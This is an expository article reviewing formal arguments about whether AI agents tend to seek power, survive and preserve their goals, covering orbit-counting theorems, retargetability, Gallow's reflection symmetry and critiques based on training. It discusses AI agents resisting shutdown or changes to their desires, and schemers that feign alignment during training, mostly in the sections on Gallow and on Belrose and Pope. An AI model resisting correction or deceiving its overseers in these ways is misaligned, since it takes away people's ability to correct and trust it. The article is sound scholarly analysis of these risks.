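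For an agent that maximises expected utility, the proof extends the one above. If a utility function strictly favours S, the relabelling that exchanges S with L₁ produces a new function, in which the best lottery in L₁ has the value that the best lottery in S had before. S takes the old value of L₁, and the other copies keep their old, lower values. So the new function strictly favours L and ranks L₁ above every other copy. The relabelling for L₂ ranks L₂ above L₁ instead, so the two relabellings can never produce the same function. Each function that favours S therefore has *n* different partners that favour L, and it shares none of them with any other function that favours S.

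If *k* members of an orbit rank S strictly above L, at least *nk* rank L strictly above S. L is therefore strictly better for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the members that are not indifferent, and the indifferent members rank the two equally. So **L is at least as good as S for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of every orbit**. This fraction is 1/2 for one copy, 2/3 for two, 90% for nine and about 99.8% for 500. If a patient agent can either let itself be shut down or end up in any of 99 other permanent states, staying on is at least as good as shutting down for at least 99% of every orbit.

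The condition that each relabelling leaves the other copies alone prevents double counting. Suppose an agent can choose only between candy and chocolate, although hugs and tea also exist. Swapping candy and chocolate turns the candy option into the chocolate option, whether or not hugs and tea are also swapped. If these two relabellings counted as two copies, the bound would be 2/3, but exactly half the functions in an orbit without ties favour chocolate. The condition rules out the second copy because each relabelling moves the chocolate that the other produces.

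Since *n* counts outcomes, it also depends on how finely we divide them. Dividing the ways of staying on into twice as many outcomes raises the bound, even if the agent's situation is otherwise the same.

### Retargetability

The swapping proof uses the agent's optimality only to show that exchanging utilities changes its choice. Turner and Tadepalli make this their central condition. They consider any decision rule that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of choosing from S or from L. The rule is retargetable from S to L if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes S more likely into one that makes L more likely. If *n* permutations do this and no two of them ever produce the same parameter, the parameters that favour L outnumber those that favour S by at least *n* to one in every orbit.

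The parameter doesn't have to be a utility function. For example, a machine could have a dial numbered from 1 to 6 and choose S if the dial is at 1 and L otherwise. Exchanging 1 with any of the other five numbers changes its choice, so *n* is 5. A machine that always chooses S isn't retargetable, because the dial setting makes no difference.

Turner and Tadepalli compare several rules in the video game Pac-Man, where a player who meets a ghost dies. They simplify the game to three final outcomes (death, a cherry and an apple) with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table shows the probability of survival for each possible utility of death. Each column covers two of the six permutations.

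| Decision rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome with the highest utility | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose the outcome with the lowest utility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose each outcome with probability proportional to *e* raised to its utility | 0.007 | 0.993 | Nearly 1 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Choose an outcome at random | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

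The first three rules make survival more likely than death in four of the six permutations. The fourth describes a satisficer, an agent that settles for anything good enough. It makes survival more likely in two permutations and equally likely in the other four. It never makes death more likely, so it satisfies the theorem too. More generally, the bound holds for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries, including rules for agents that aim lower or make occasional mistakes, provided that L contains *n* copies of S and the relabellings leave the full set of available lotteries unchanged.

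This generality also makes the result less informative about motives. Every row in the table averages 2/3, even the one for the agent that ignores its utilities, because a rule that treats all outcomes alike must choose each of the three equally often across an orbit. A majority for survival may therefore reflect only that two of the three outcomes involve surviving, and doesn't show that an agent values survival as a means to its ends.

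But choosing an outcome at random is very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a randomly chosen destination instead of turning the steering wheel at random. A player who presses buttons at random is soon caught by a ghost, while one who picks a final outcome at random and has the skill to reach it will usually have to stay alive for a while.

Skill matters for the same reason when an agent learns by trial and error. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items such as keys and swords. Suppose training rewards an agent for the items it holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever the rewards are, so changing the rewards can't retarget it to other rooms. But if an algorithm that can explore the neighbouring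 rooms learns to stay in the first room for the key there, swapping the rewards given for keys and swords makes it leave to find a sword.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate from such cases that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will produce agents that tend to seek power in the real world. The theorem alone doesn't justify the step from the game to the real world, because the permutations in this case rearrange the rewards that developers use in training, and developers don't choose those rewards at random. Turner and Tadepalli also say their results would give no cause for concern if an AI is aligned or its decision rule isn't retargetable. Turner now thinks some of the speculation about AI that he based on these theorems was wrong, but he still accepts the mathematics.

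The result also depends on what the permutations rearrange. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the parameter assigns a reward to each move, we can exchange the reward for climbing down with that of any other move. For at least four fifths of the parameters in every orbit, some other move is then rewarded at least as highly, and the player usually dies. If the parameter instead assigns rewards to final outcomes, climbing down is better under most permutations, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over moves as less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful, since people who direct an agent usually care about what it achieves.

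### Why counting orbits amounts to assuming symmetry

The orbit theorems are equivalent to statements about all symmetric probability distributions over utility functions, although they are stated without any probability distribution. The proof first shows that every symmetric distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions over orbits.

Drawing a utility function from a symmetric distribution is the same as picking an orbit in some way and then picking one of its members with equal probability. If we draw *u* from the distribution and then apply a permutation of the outcomes chosen uniformly at random, the result has the same distribution as *u*, because no permutation changes a symmetric distribution. But once *u* is known, the random permutation makes every member of its orbit equally probable. With three outcomes, for example, there are six permutations. If *u* is (1, 0.4, 0), each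 of the six members of its orbit comes from one permutation. If *u* is (1, 0, 0), each of the three members comes from two.

Suppose that in every orbit, L is at least as good as S under at least half the utility functions. Then for any symmetric distribution, the probability that L is at least as good as S is at least 1/2 whichever orbit the drawn function belongs to, so it is at least 1/2 overall.

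The converse also holds. Suppose L is at least as good as S under fewer than half the utility functions in some orbit. The uniform distribution over that orbit is symmetric, and under it the probability that L is at least as good as S is below 1/2. So L is at least as good as S under at least half of every orbit exactly when every symmetric distribution gives this a probability of at least 1/2. The same argument works with *n*/(*n* + 1) in place of 1/2. It also works for strict preferences. Utility functions that make L strictly better outnumber those that make S strictly better by at least *n* to one in every orbit exactly when every symmetric distribution makes a strict preference for L at least *n* times as probable as one for S.

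Tarsney's regularity condition doesn't make the claim easier to satisfy. If more members of some orbit strictly favour S than strictly favour L, a mixture that nearly always draws from that orbit can be symmetric and regular and still make S more likely to be favoured than L. So with one copy, the orbit count supports the same kind of prediction for a random agent as Proposition 3 does when its permutations are limited to exchanges of pairs.

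The move from IID rewards to orbits was still an advance, because the 2021 results also cover distributions in which the utilities of different outcomes depend on one another. But the orbit count supports predictions about a random agent only when the distribution over utility functions is symmetric. It gives each permutation the same weight, so it can mislead when candy is the agent's likely favourite.

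### Most versions of a prior

The 2021 theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to any distribution over reward functions, symmetric or not. One such distribution is a prior, which expresses someone's beliefs about the agent's goals before seeing how it behaves. If the environment has the right structure, at least half of the permuted versions of any prior make the larger option at least as likely to be optimal as the smaller one. But a person holds only one of those versions, and the theorems don't establish whether it is in that half.

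The distribution with candy as the favourite 90% of the time has three different versions, one for each possible favourite:

| Favourite with probability 90% | Probability that waiting is better |
|---|---|
| Candy | 10% |
| Chocolate | 95% |
| A hug | 95% |

In the last two rows, candy is best only 5% of the time, because it shares the remaining 10% equally with the third outcome. Two of the three versions make waiting more likely, as the theorem implies. Someone who knows that developers trained the agent to fetch candy has the prior in the first row, and should expect the agent to take the candy. The other two versions describe agents trained to fetch something else.

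Permuting a symmetric prior leaves it unchanged, so a claim about most of its permuted versions is a claim about the prior itself. For any other prior, we need further information to know whether the claim applies to it. Turner has derived a much weaker bound for priors that favour simple reward functions by showing that permuting a function adds little to its complexity. Thorstad doubts that a trained agent could easily have had the permuted values.

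Someone who claims not to know which version of the prior is correct could instead give the three versions equal probability. The probability that waiting is better would then be the average of 10%, 95% and 95%, or 2/3. Giving the versions equal probability assumes the symmetry that the orbit count was supposed to make unnecessary, because averaging all the versions of a prior always produces a symmetric distribution.

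## The case that random desires favour few particular means

Orbit counts compare utility functions that differ only in which outcomes get which utilities. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow relies on a different symmetry, in which each outcome is as likely to have a high utility as a low one. Gallow grants that we should treat a superintelligent agent's desires as random, but concludes that random desires favour only acts that leave little to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or lead to further choices.

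### Reflection symmetry in place of permutations

Gallow represents desires by a function that gives a number to every way the world might turn out, which amounts to a utility function over outcomes. According to the paper's appendix, an agent's desires are randomly sampled if their distribution meets four conditions:

- each outcome's utility varies continuously, so no exact value has positive probability;
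- the average utility is the same number, μ, for every outcome;
- each outcome's utility is as likely to lie a given distance above μ as the same distance below it, which is reflection symmetry;
- the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

These conditions do not require the distribution to be symmetric under permutations, because they allow some outcomes' utilities to vary more than others'. Suppose candy's utility is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, while the utilities of chocolate and a hug are each uniform between 0 and 1. All three utilities have a mean of 0.5, and if they are independent, they satisfy Gallow's conditions. But swapping candy and chocolate changes the distribution, since candy could then have a utility of 0.9.

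The difference affects the choice between taking candy and waiting for chocolate or a hug. With these ranges, the agent waits about 75% of the time. If candy has the wide range and the other two have the narrow one, the probability of waiting is about 53%. Gallow's conditions guarantee only that it lies between 50% and 75%, whereas it is exactly 2/3 under every permutation-symmetric distribution without ties.

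Permutation symmetry doesn't imply Gallow's conditions either. Picking at random from the permutations of (1, 0.4, 0) violates independence, and drawing each utility independently from the same asymmetric distribution violates reflection symmetry. Reflection turns an agent that is happy with nearly every outcome into one that is happy with hardly any, so reflection symmetry makes the two equally likely, which permutation symmetry doesn't require.

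### Small-world and grand-world decisions

Several of Gallow's results depend on how much information an outcome contains. In a small-world decision, at least one outcome could follow from more than one act. In a grand-world decision, each outcome could follow from only one act, because outcomes include which act the agent chose or what happened along the way. For example, an agent might open one of two boxes, either of which could contain candy. The decision is small-world if the outcome is just "candy", and grand-world if the outcomes are "candy from the left box" and "candy from the right box". In the grand-world version, the agent may also care which box the candy came from.

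Suppose an agent can choose candy, chocolate or a hug for certain, or let a lottery pick one of the three. In the small-world version, no utility function makes the lottery better than all three certain options, because the lottery's expected utility is an average of their utilities and can't exceed the largest. In the grand-world version, getting candy by chance is a different outcome from choosing candy, so an agent that enjoys surprises may like the lottery best. Gallow proves that for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many utility functions make it the unique best choice.

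Gallow thinks we should use grand-world decisions to predict what real agents will do. An agent that most wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to turn humans into raw material, and a model shouldn't exclude this possibility in advance. Using grand-world decisions affects the comparison with Tarsney because two acts in such a decision never offer the same lottery, so neither can give more power than the other by inclusion.

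### Even odds between any two acts

Gallow's Proposition 3 implies that a randomly sampled agent is as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A, whatever the acts are. It holds for small-world and grand-world decisions alike. To see why, write the difference between the expected utilities of the two acts as

EU(A) − EU(B) = c₁u(o₁) + c₂u(o₂) + … + cₙu(oₙ),

where each c is the probability of that outcome under A minus its probability under B. The c's add up to zero, since each act's probabilities add up to 1. Now reflect every utility about the common average, replacing u with 2μ − u. The μ terms cancel, and the difference keeps its size but changes its sign. Gallow's conditions make the reflected utilities exactly as likely as the originals, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative.

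Reflection reverses all of an agent's preferences between lotteries. The proposition therefore depends on the assumption that every agent is as likely as one with the opposite preferences. Gallow's proof uses characteristic functions, a standard tool for studying sums of independent variables. The reflection argument works even if the utilities are not independent, as long as their distribution stays the same when they are all reflected together.

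We can test how much reflection contributes by comparing certain candy with a lottery that gives candy, chocolate or a hug with probability 1/3 each. Suppose the utilities are IID, without ties. If candy is the agent's favourite, it takes the certain candy, and if candy is its least favourite, it takes the lottery. If candy comes second, the agent takes the certain candy only if candy's utility is closer to that of its favourite than to that of its least favourite. Let *q* be the probability that a middle utility is closer to the top. The agent then takes the certain candy with probability

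1/3 + (1/3 × *q*).

Reflection symmetry makes *q* equal to 1/2, so the agent takes the certain candy with probability 1/2, as Proposition 3 implies.

But suppose each utility comes from an exponential distribution, with density e⁻ˣ for positive *x*, so that low utilities are common and high ones are rare. The certain candy is better if its utility exceeds half the sum, S, of the other two. An exponential draw exceeds any positive number *s* with probability e⁻ˢ, so the probability that the certain candy is better is the average of e^(−S/2). Each of the other two outcomes contributes a factor of 2/3, giving 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. This is below one half because the middle utility is now closer to the top one than to the bottom one only a third of the time.

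This distribution is IID, so permutations leave it unchanged. Exponential utilities have no upper limit, but dividing an agent's utilities by their maximum plus 1 brings them all below 1 without changing its preferences. The resulting distribution meets all three of Tarsney's conditions. Permutation symmetry alone allows any probability from 1/3 to 2/3 here, since *q* can be anything from 0 to 1. So the exact even odds come from a further assumption that treats high and low utilities alike.

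### Choices between three or more acts

Even odds between each pair of acts do not make all the acts equally likely to be best. To show this, Gallow adds the assumption that utilities are IID draws from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected utility of an act then also follows a bell curve, whose standard deviation is proportional to

‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where the p's are the probabilities that the act gives to the outcomes. This quantity is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 1/2 for an even lottery over four outcomes. It is smaller when an act spreads its probability more widely, or in Gallow's phrase leaves more up to chance.

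Proposition 4 implies that in a grand-world decision, an act is more likely to be best the less it leaves to chance, if the other acts stay the same. Suppose A leads to one outcome for certain, while B and C are lotteries that each give four outcomes equal chances, with no outcome in common. A is best with probability of about 40%, and B and C with about 30% each, although in any pair of these acts, each is equally likely to be the better one. A lottery over several outcomes averages good ones with bad ones, so most agents rank it near the middle. Agents rank the certain outcome first more often than they do either lottery, and they rank it last as often as first.

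Gallow sees little connection between this tendency and Bostrom's list. If anything, an agent that improves its own cognition may leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. For a sufficiently disruptive agent, staying alive may leave more to chance than dying. A reader of an early draft suggested that the tendency would favour eliminating other agents, since they make the world less predictable. Gallow answered that even if the world would be predictable once humans were gone, a plan to eliminate them might not be, because its results could depend on how humans respond.

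The tendency can also be real without making any particular act likely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to a related point, that an AI system might want power but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. A state that seeks power, for example, need not destroy all its competitors, because it may also care a little about the people who live in them.

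According to Proposition 5, a randomly sampled agent facing a grand-world decision between *n* acts chooses each with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. An act has a probability of 1/2 of beating its first rival. If it does, its expected utility is probably high, which can only raise its probability of beating the next. Multiplying *n* − 1 factors of at least 1/2 gives the bound, which is 25% for three acts, 12.5% for four and about 0.1% for eleven. An act's probability of being chosen also can't exceed 1/2, because it has to beat every rival and beats any one of them with probability 1/2.

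### Keeping desires and keeping choices open

These results carry over to a series of choices if we treat each complete plan as one act. A resolute agent chooses this way, adopting the best plan at the start and sticking to it. A sophisticated agent instead predicts what it will want to do at each later step and takes that into account now. Gallow illustrates the difference with an agent that wants only paperclips and will have a chance to hand one over. A perfect predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would hand one over. Before deciding whether to hand one over, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction.

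Suppose the agent always picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had picked. If it hears the prediction, it will keep the last paperclip, since handing it over can no longer be good news. If it doesn't hear the prediction, it will hand the paperclip over. A sophisticated agent therefore pays not to hear the prediction and ends up with 9 paperclips, while a resolute agent refuses to pay, hands over one paperclip even after hearing the prediction, and ends up with 99. If nobody has predicted the agent's choices and its desires stay the same, sophisticated and resolute choice lead an expected utility maximiser to the same first choice, because the rest of the best plan remains best at every later step.

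Both kinds of agent tend to keep choices open. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, only one of the ten plans takes the first prize. If the utilities are IID normal, each plan is equally likely to be best, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 90%. A sophisticated agent reaches the same result by comparing the first prize with the best of the other nine.

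Preserving desires has a similar advantage. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between candy and chocolate, or change its desires so that it will choose candy. If agents care only about which sweet they get, the half that prefer chocolate will keep their desires, and the other half will be indifferent. If indifferent agents choose at random, an agent keeps its desires with probability 75%. In the grand-world version, an agent may also care whether its desires change, so there are three outcomes: candy after a change, candy without a change, and chocolate without a change. With IID utilities, one of the two outcomes without a change is best with probability 2/3, so the agent keeps its desires with that probability.

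Gallow expects this mechanism to work in many other decisions and considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. An agent that wants to keep its desires may resist a shutdown meant to change them. But it doesn't follow that the agent would attack humans, who might help satisfy its desires as well as threaten them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the general claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's narrower calculation concerns only what an agent would choose if it judged a change to its desires by the ones it has beforehand.

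A tendency to keep choices open can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin by playing, so Gallow concludes that the agent will probably play, other things being equal. Plans with more rounds leave more to chance, which makes the agent less likely to play, but this effect need not outweigh the greater number of plans that begin by playing. With at most two rounds, there are five outcomes: stopping at once, dying in the first round, surviving the first round and then stopping, dying in the second, and surviving both. If the utilities of these outcomes are IID and normal, the agent has about a 64% chance of playing the first round.

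The example refutes the claim that random agents always lean towards survival. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom, whose thesis is about a wide range of situations. Gallow concludes that for most items on the list, there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely to pursue them than not. This leaves open how common those decisions are, and Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to them.

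### Objections to the distribution

Gallow (2023) first posted the argument as a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, and several commenters objected to its conditions on desires. One suspected that no distribution could satisfy them if the sets of possible worlds and desires were unbounded. This doesn't affect the results as stated, because Gallow assumes finitely many outcomes, and in that case independent normal draws satisfy every condition.

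Independence attracted more criticism. We would expect an agent to value two futures similarly if they differ only in the colour of one car. But under independence, if we find out that the agent loves one of them, we learn nothing about how much it values the other. A commenter proposed a Gaussian process instead, in which utilities are jointly normal and more similar outcomes have more strongly correlated utilities.

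Proposition 3 still holds after this change if the average utility is the same for every outcome, because reflecting all the utilities together leaves such a distribution unchanged. The lower bound in Proposition 5 no longer holds. For example, suppose an agent can have one, two or three sweets, and the utility of two is always halfway between the utilities of one and three. Two sweets can then never be the agent's unique favourite, so the probability of choosing them is zero instead of at least 25%.

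Jeremy Gillen objected, in an exchange with Gallow, that even odds between two complete plans don't determine which first step is likely. Almost all the best plans could begin by improving technology, even if any plan that begins that way has even odds against any plan that doesn't. Gillen described an agent that makes a million small edits to a world represented by 1,000 numbers and can improve its technology early on to make the later edits larger. Gallow replied that more plans may begin with the improvement, but that these plans may also leave more to chance, which would have the opposite effect. Gallow did not know which effect would be stronger. Gillen then changed the example to remove both effects, by making the world predictable and giving the agent the same number of actions whether or not it improves its technology.

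Under Gallow's assumptions, the improvement now has no advantage. If each sequence of actions leads to its own outcome and the utilities are IID, every first action begins equally many sequences and is equally likely to be best. But this changes if similar outcomes have similar utilities. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a line, and each step away from the middle changes the utility of ending up there by an independent, normally distributed amount with mean zero. Small edits let the agent finish one step to the left or right, and large edits let it finish ten steps to the left or right. In any pair of these four endpoints, each is equally likely to be better, as Proposition 3 requires. But the better distant endpoint has higher utility than the better near one with probability of about 68%, because the distant endpoints differ more in utility and the agent can choose the better of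 them.

The example supports Gillen's objection and shows why independence matters. Having more control is valuable to an agent that can reach very different outcomes, but under independence the smallest difference between outcomes counts as much as the largest.

Gallow replied that critics of the distribution should propose an alternative. The thesis that random desires favour power has no meaning without some distribution, and Gallow had chosen the one that seemed most natural given the orthogonality thesis. The Gaussian process partly meets the demand for an alternative, but someone must still decide which outcomes count as similar, and Gallow can fairly ask how we would know that about an agent whose desires might be entirely alien. Another commenter rejected the search for a natural distribution, arguing that every distribution is arbitrary except the one that actual training produces.

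### Where Gallow and Tarsney agree

Tarsney describes Gallow's case as mainly negative, since it argues that convergent power-seeking lacks support without claiming to prove that agents will avoid power. Both philosophers see some truth in instrumental convergence, and they agree on the simplest cases. For example, if utilities are IID, continuous and symmetric about their average, both approaches give the same probability that an agent will wait instead of taking candy. In such cases, the tendency to keep choices open that Gallow describes is close to what Tarsney calls power.

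They differ more over how often survival or resources bring such choices without a drawback that the agent cares about. Some people argue that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources with only minor drawbacks and so would be likelier to pursue them. Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so assuming that the drawbacks are minor already assumes something about its desires. For example, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by stopping to develop advanced technology. Tarsney also expects that when seeking power has such drawbacks, power is less useful for predicting an agent's choices. Both hold that estimating the danger from real AI systems requires evidence about the goals those systems will have.

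## The case that trained goals are not random draws

Several critics argue that a symmetric distribution covers the goals an agent could have in principle, while training makes some of them far more likely than others. An agent that likes candy best will take it, even if it would wait under most permutations of its utilities. Counting permutations could help to predict an agent whose goals we don't know, but developers choose the data and rewards that shape an AI system, so they are rarely as ignorant about its goals as a symmetric distribution implies.

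### Values an agent could easily have had

Thorstad presses the objection with an environment from Turner and colleagues' paper. An agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Once inside a room, it can move around but can't leave. Suppose it values being shut down at 3, the best states in the left room at 2, the best states in the right room at 1 and everything else at 0. It will shut itself down. It would go left if the 3 were swapped with one of the 2s, or right if the 3 were swapped with one of the 1s. Thorstad calls facts about what the agent would do under such swaps motivationally inert, because the agent acts only on the values it has.

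The permutations would matter if they described agents that developers might easily have produced instead. An agent that shuts itself down would then be a lucky accident, and developers who trained many similar agents should expect many of them to resist shutdown. Thorstad considers this the most natural reading of the argument, but points out that Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training or the learning of values, so it can't show which agents developers might easily have produced.

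Thorstad gives the example of a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values these outcomes at 1 and −100. The only other member of the orbit swaps these values, so robbery is the best option in half the orbit. Thorstad denies that he could easily have had the swapped values, even with different parents, genes and upbringing. If he could also blackmail or murder her, which he values at −150 and −500, some crime would be the best option in three quarters of the permutations. With 99 possible crimes, the share would be 99%. But the number of crimes available to Thorstad has almost no effect on the chance that he will commit one.

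This shows that an orbit count can rise towards 100% while the probability of the act stays the same, but not that training an AI is as reliable as bringing up a child. Thorstad can be confident about himself because we know a lot about how people turn out, and the argument needs comparable knowledge about machines. He offers some evidence from language models. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave moral reasons.

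That answer is evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, but leaves it to those who think the motivation will be missing to argue for that view.

The same version objects that the theorems don't address how designers choose reward functions. They prove that permuting a desirable reward function can produce many undesirable ones, which shows at most that designers must use some judgement. Picking the right rewards may be hard, but the theorems don't prove that it is.

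### When a different reward would have changed the agent

Turner and Tadepalli have a partial reply, since their theorem applies to trained agents that fall well short of maximising reward. It requires only that exchanging the rewards changes what the agent does. If training meets this condition, a developer could produce the permuted values by swapping two rewards.

If training can produce an agent to match any assignment of rewards, the agent is easier to control, because developers can choose the assignment that produces the agent they want. Getting an agent that accepts shutdown would be a matter of luck only if developers chose the rewards at random.

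Goal misgeneralisation is a different problem, in which developers choose suitable rewards but the agent learns some other goal. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but also learned the goal of collecting keys. In an environment full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on broader data, and says that no known error is nearly severe enough to lead an agent to disempower humanity.

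Training could also make dangerous goals more likely than a random draw would. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a capable system with a misaligned goal would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and that the high rewards it earned would reinforce that goal. If that is right, a trained agent might be more likely to seek power than one with a randomly drawn goal. Without the symmetry assumption, then, the probability of power-seeking depends on how training works and is not necessarily lower.

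### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training by counting only the goals compatible with it. They represent a goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one developers used. A goal is training-compatible if the trained agent's actions are optimal for it in every state the agent visited during training.

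One example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent with the goal of getting the coin would have behaved the same as one with the goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that the agent arrives in a new state, where it can shut down or continue to other states that it never visited in training. The rewards of these states didn't affect its behaviour in training, so permuting these rewards turns one training-compatible goal into another. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't return from the new state to the states it visited in training. The proof also requires that no action available in training could have led to the new states. Otherwise, moving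 a high reward to one of them might give the agent a reason to act differently in training. Both conditions hold if, for example, the new state belongs to a separate level of a game.

The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it may be able to return to another state repeatedly. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and the agent can stay in a room forever. Its discounted visits to the room add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so it prefers shutdown to staying only if the reward for shutdown is more than ten times the room's. Exchanging the two rewards reverses that preference. If there are *n* such rooms, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that the agent prefers carrying on under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in every orbit, leaving aside those that make it indifferent.

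To turn this count into a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. This assumes symmetry only among outcomes that the agent did not encounter in training. It is a much weaker assumption than symmetry among all outcomes, because training can still fully determine what the agent wants in familiar situations. But it implies that the agent's preferences among new outcomes cannot be predicted from those wants. If an agent learned to fetch candy in one house, candy in a second house would count as a new state, and the agent would be no more likely to want candy there than chocolate.

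The agent in CoinRun learned a goal its developers did not intend, but its preference among the new states was not arbitrary, because it kept doing something that had worked in training. Someone who had looked at the training levels could have listed "run to the end" as one of a few likely mistakes.

The result also depends on the assumption that no reward is negative. Suppose there is one room, the discount rate is 0.9, and the two rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown is better for only 5% of agents. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, so that they lie between −1 and 0, shutdown is better for 95%, because an agent that stays in the room collects a negative reward repeatedly. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't affect a choice between lotteries, but it matters here because the agent collects more rewards by staying than by shutting down.

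Krakovna and Kramar list most of these assumptions and ask for research into how likely they are to hold. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes their result as moving the idealisation from optimality to training compatibility "rather than discharging it". The result also still assumes that the agent acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned.

### The parallel with overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against a related argument about scheming, which Joe Carlsmith set out in a report. A schemer is an AI that pretends during training to share its developers' aims in order to pursue its own later. According to the argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training, whereas a non-schemer needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore "more" schemers, so without other information we should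 expect training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope respond with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. A neural network overfits if it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. To generalise, a network must give specific answers to new examples, while an overfitting network can give almost any answers. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise, which by the same reasoning implies that networks should overfit, but they usually generalise.

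They illustrate this with a network trained to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. Training covered only 992 problems, and a function that gets those right could answer the more than 99.9 million others in any way. If we picked one of these functions at random, we should expect it to get about 0.005% of the other problems right. But real networks trained on the 992 problems learn to solve new ones.

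Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by rewarding failure on examples outside the training set. These networks got nearly all their training examples right but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. A normally trained network scored 98.5%. The bad networks often have internal settings similar to those of the good ones, but ordinary training still doesn't produce them.

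The no-free-lunch theorem explains why the count fails. Suppose a function assigns a value to each of finitely many points, and its distribution is permutation-invariant, meaning that swapping the values of any two points leaves every probability the same. Once we have seen the values of some points, the remaining values are equally likely to be in any order among the other points. So no method of choosing which unseen point to check next finds high values faster, on average, than any other. The addition example uses the uniform distribution over all functions, which is a special case. Learning works only if some arrangements are more probable than others, for example because similar points tend to have similar values. A utility function assigns values to outcomes, so the theorem also applies to symmetric distributions over utility functions. Under such a distribution, if we learn how much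 an agent values some outcomes, we may be able to infer how highly it tends to value the others, but not which of them it values most.

Anyone who uses a symmetric distribution for a trained agent's goals assumes that training on some outcomes can't steer the agent towards particular new outcomes. The success of machine learning is strong evidence against this as a general claim about what networks learn, but it is less clear whether that success is also evidence about goals.

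### Replies to Belrose and Pope

One reply in the comments on the essay is that the argument should count networks, not functions. Many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same function, and simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones do. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will generalise. Defenders of the counting argument say that most of the weight still falls on goals that humans would not want. But this version of the argument no longer relies on symmetry, because two members of the same orbit can have very different weights.

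Another reply is that a capable schemer would pass every test. Whatever its goal, it would do best by giving the right answers in training, so good performance is compatible with every goal. A network that adds numbers doesn't understand its situation in this way, so its success on new problems is little evidence about systems that do. The commenter who made this point also accepted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out this kind of scheming.

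The commenter was answering a critic of the counting argument, who had cited another result from CoinRun. When researchers placed the coin at random in just a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin, even though many strange goals also fitted those levels. This is good evidence about agents whose goals affect how they act in training, because a few well-chosen examples can distinguish between those goals, but no such example distinguishes a successful schemer from an honest system, since both behave the same way until the schemer sees an opportunity to act on its own goals. The overfitting parallel is therefore a much stronger argument against symmetry in general than against scheming in particular.

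Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a goal that could be swapped for another. A permutation changes an agent's utilities but not its skills, so it treats the goal as a separate component. They doubt that training would produce such a component, because a system that could pursue any goal would have to store a lot of information that is useless for its actual tasks. They see a goal as a summary of patterns in behaviour, and they think the behaviour in the training data is the best guide to those patterns.

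Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Generating more plans would turn up some that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It wouldn't make the system blackmail anyone to prevent lawsuits. The system contains an explicit objective but does not pursue it in any sensible way. The example is hypothetical, and they concede that training data can contain conflicting patterns and that it is an open question which will prevail in new situations.

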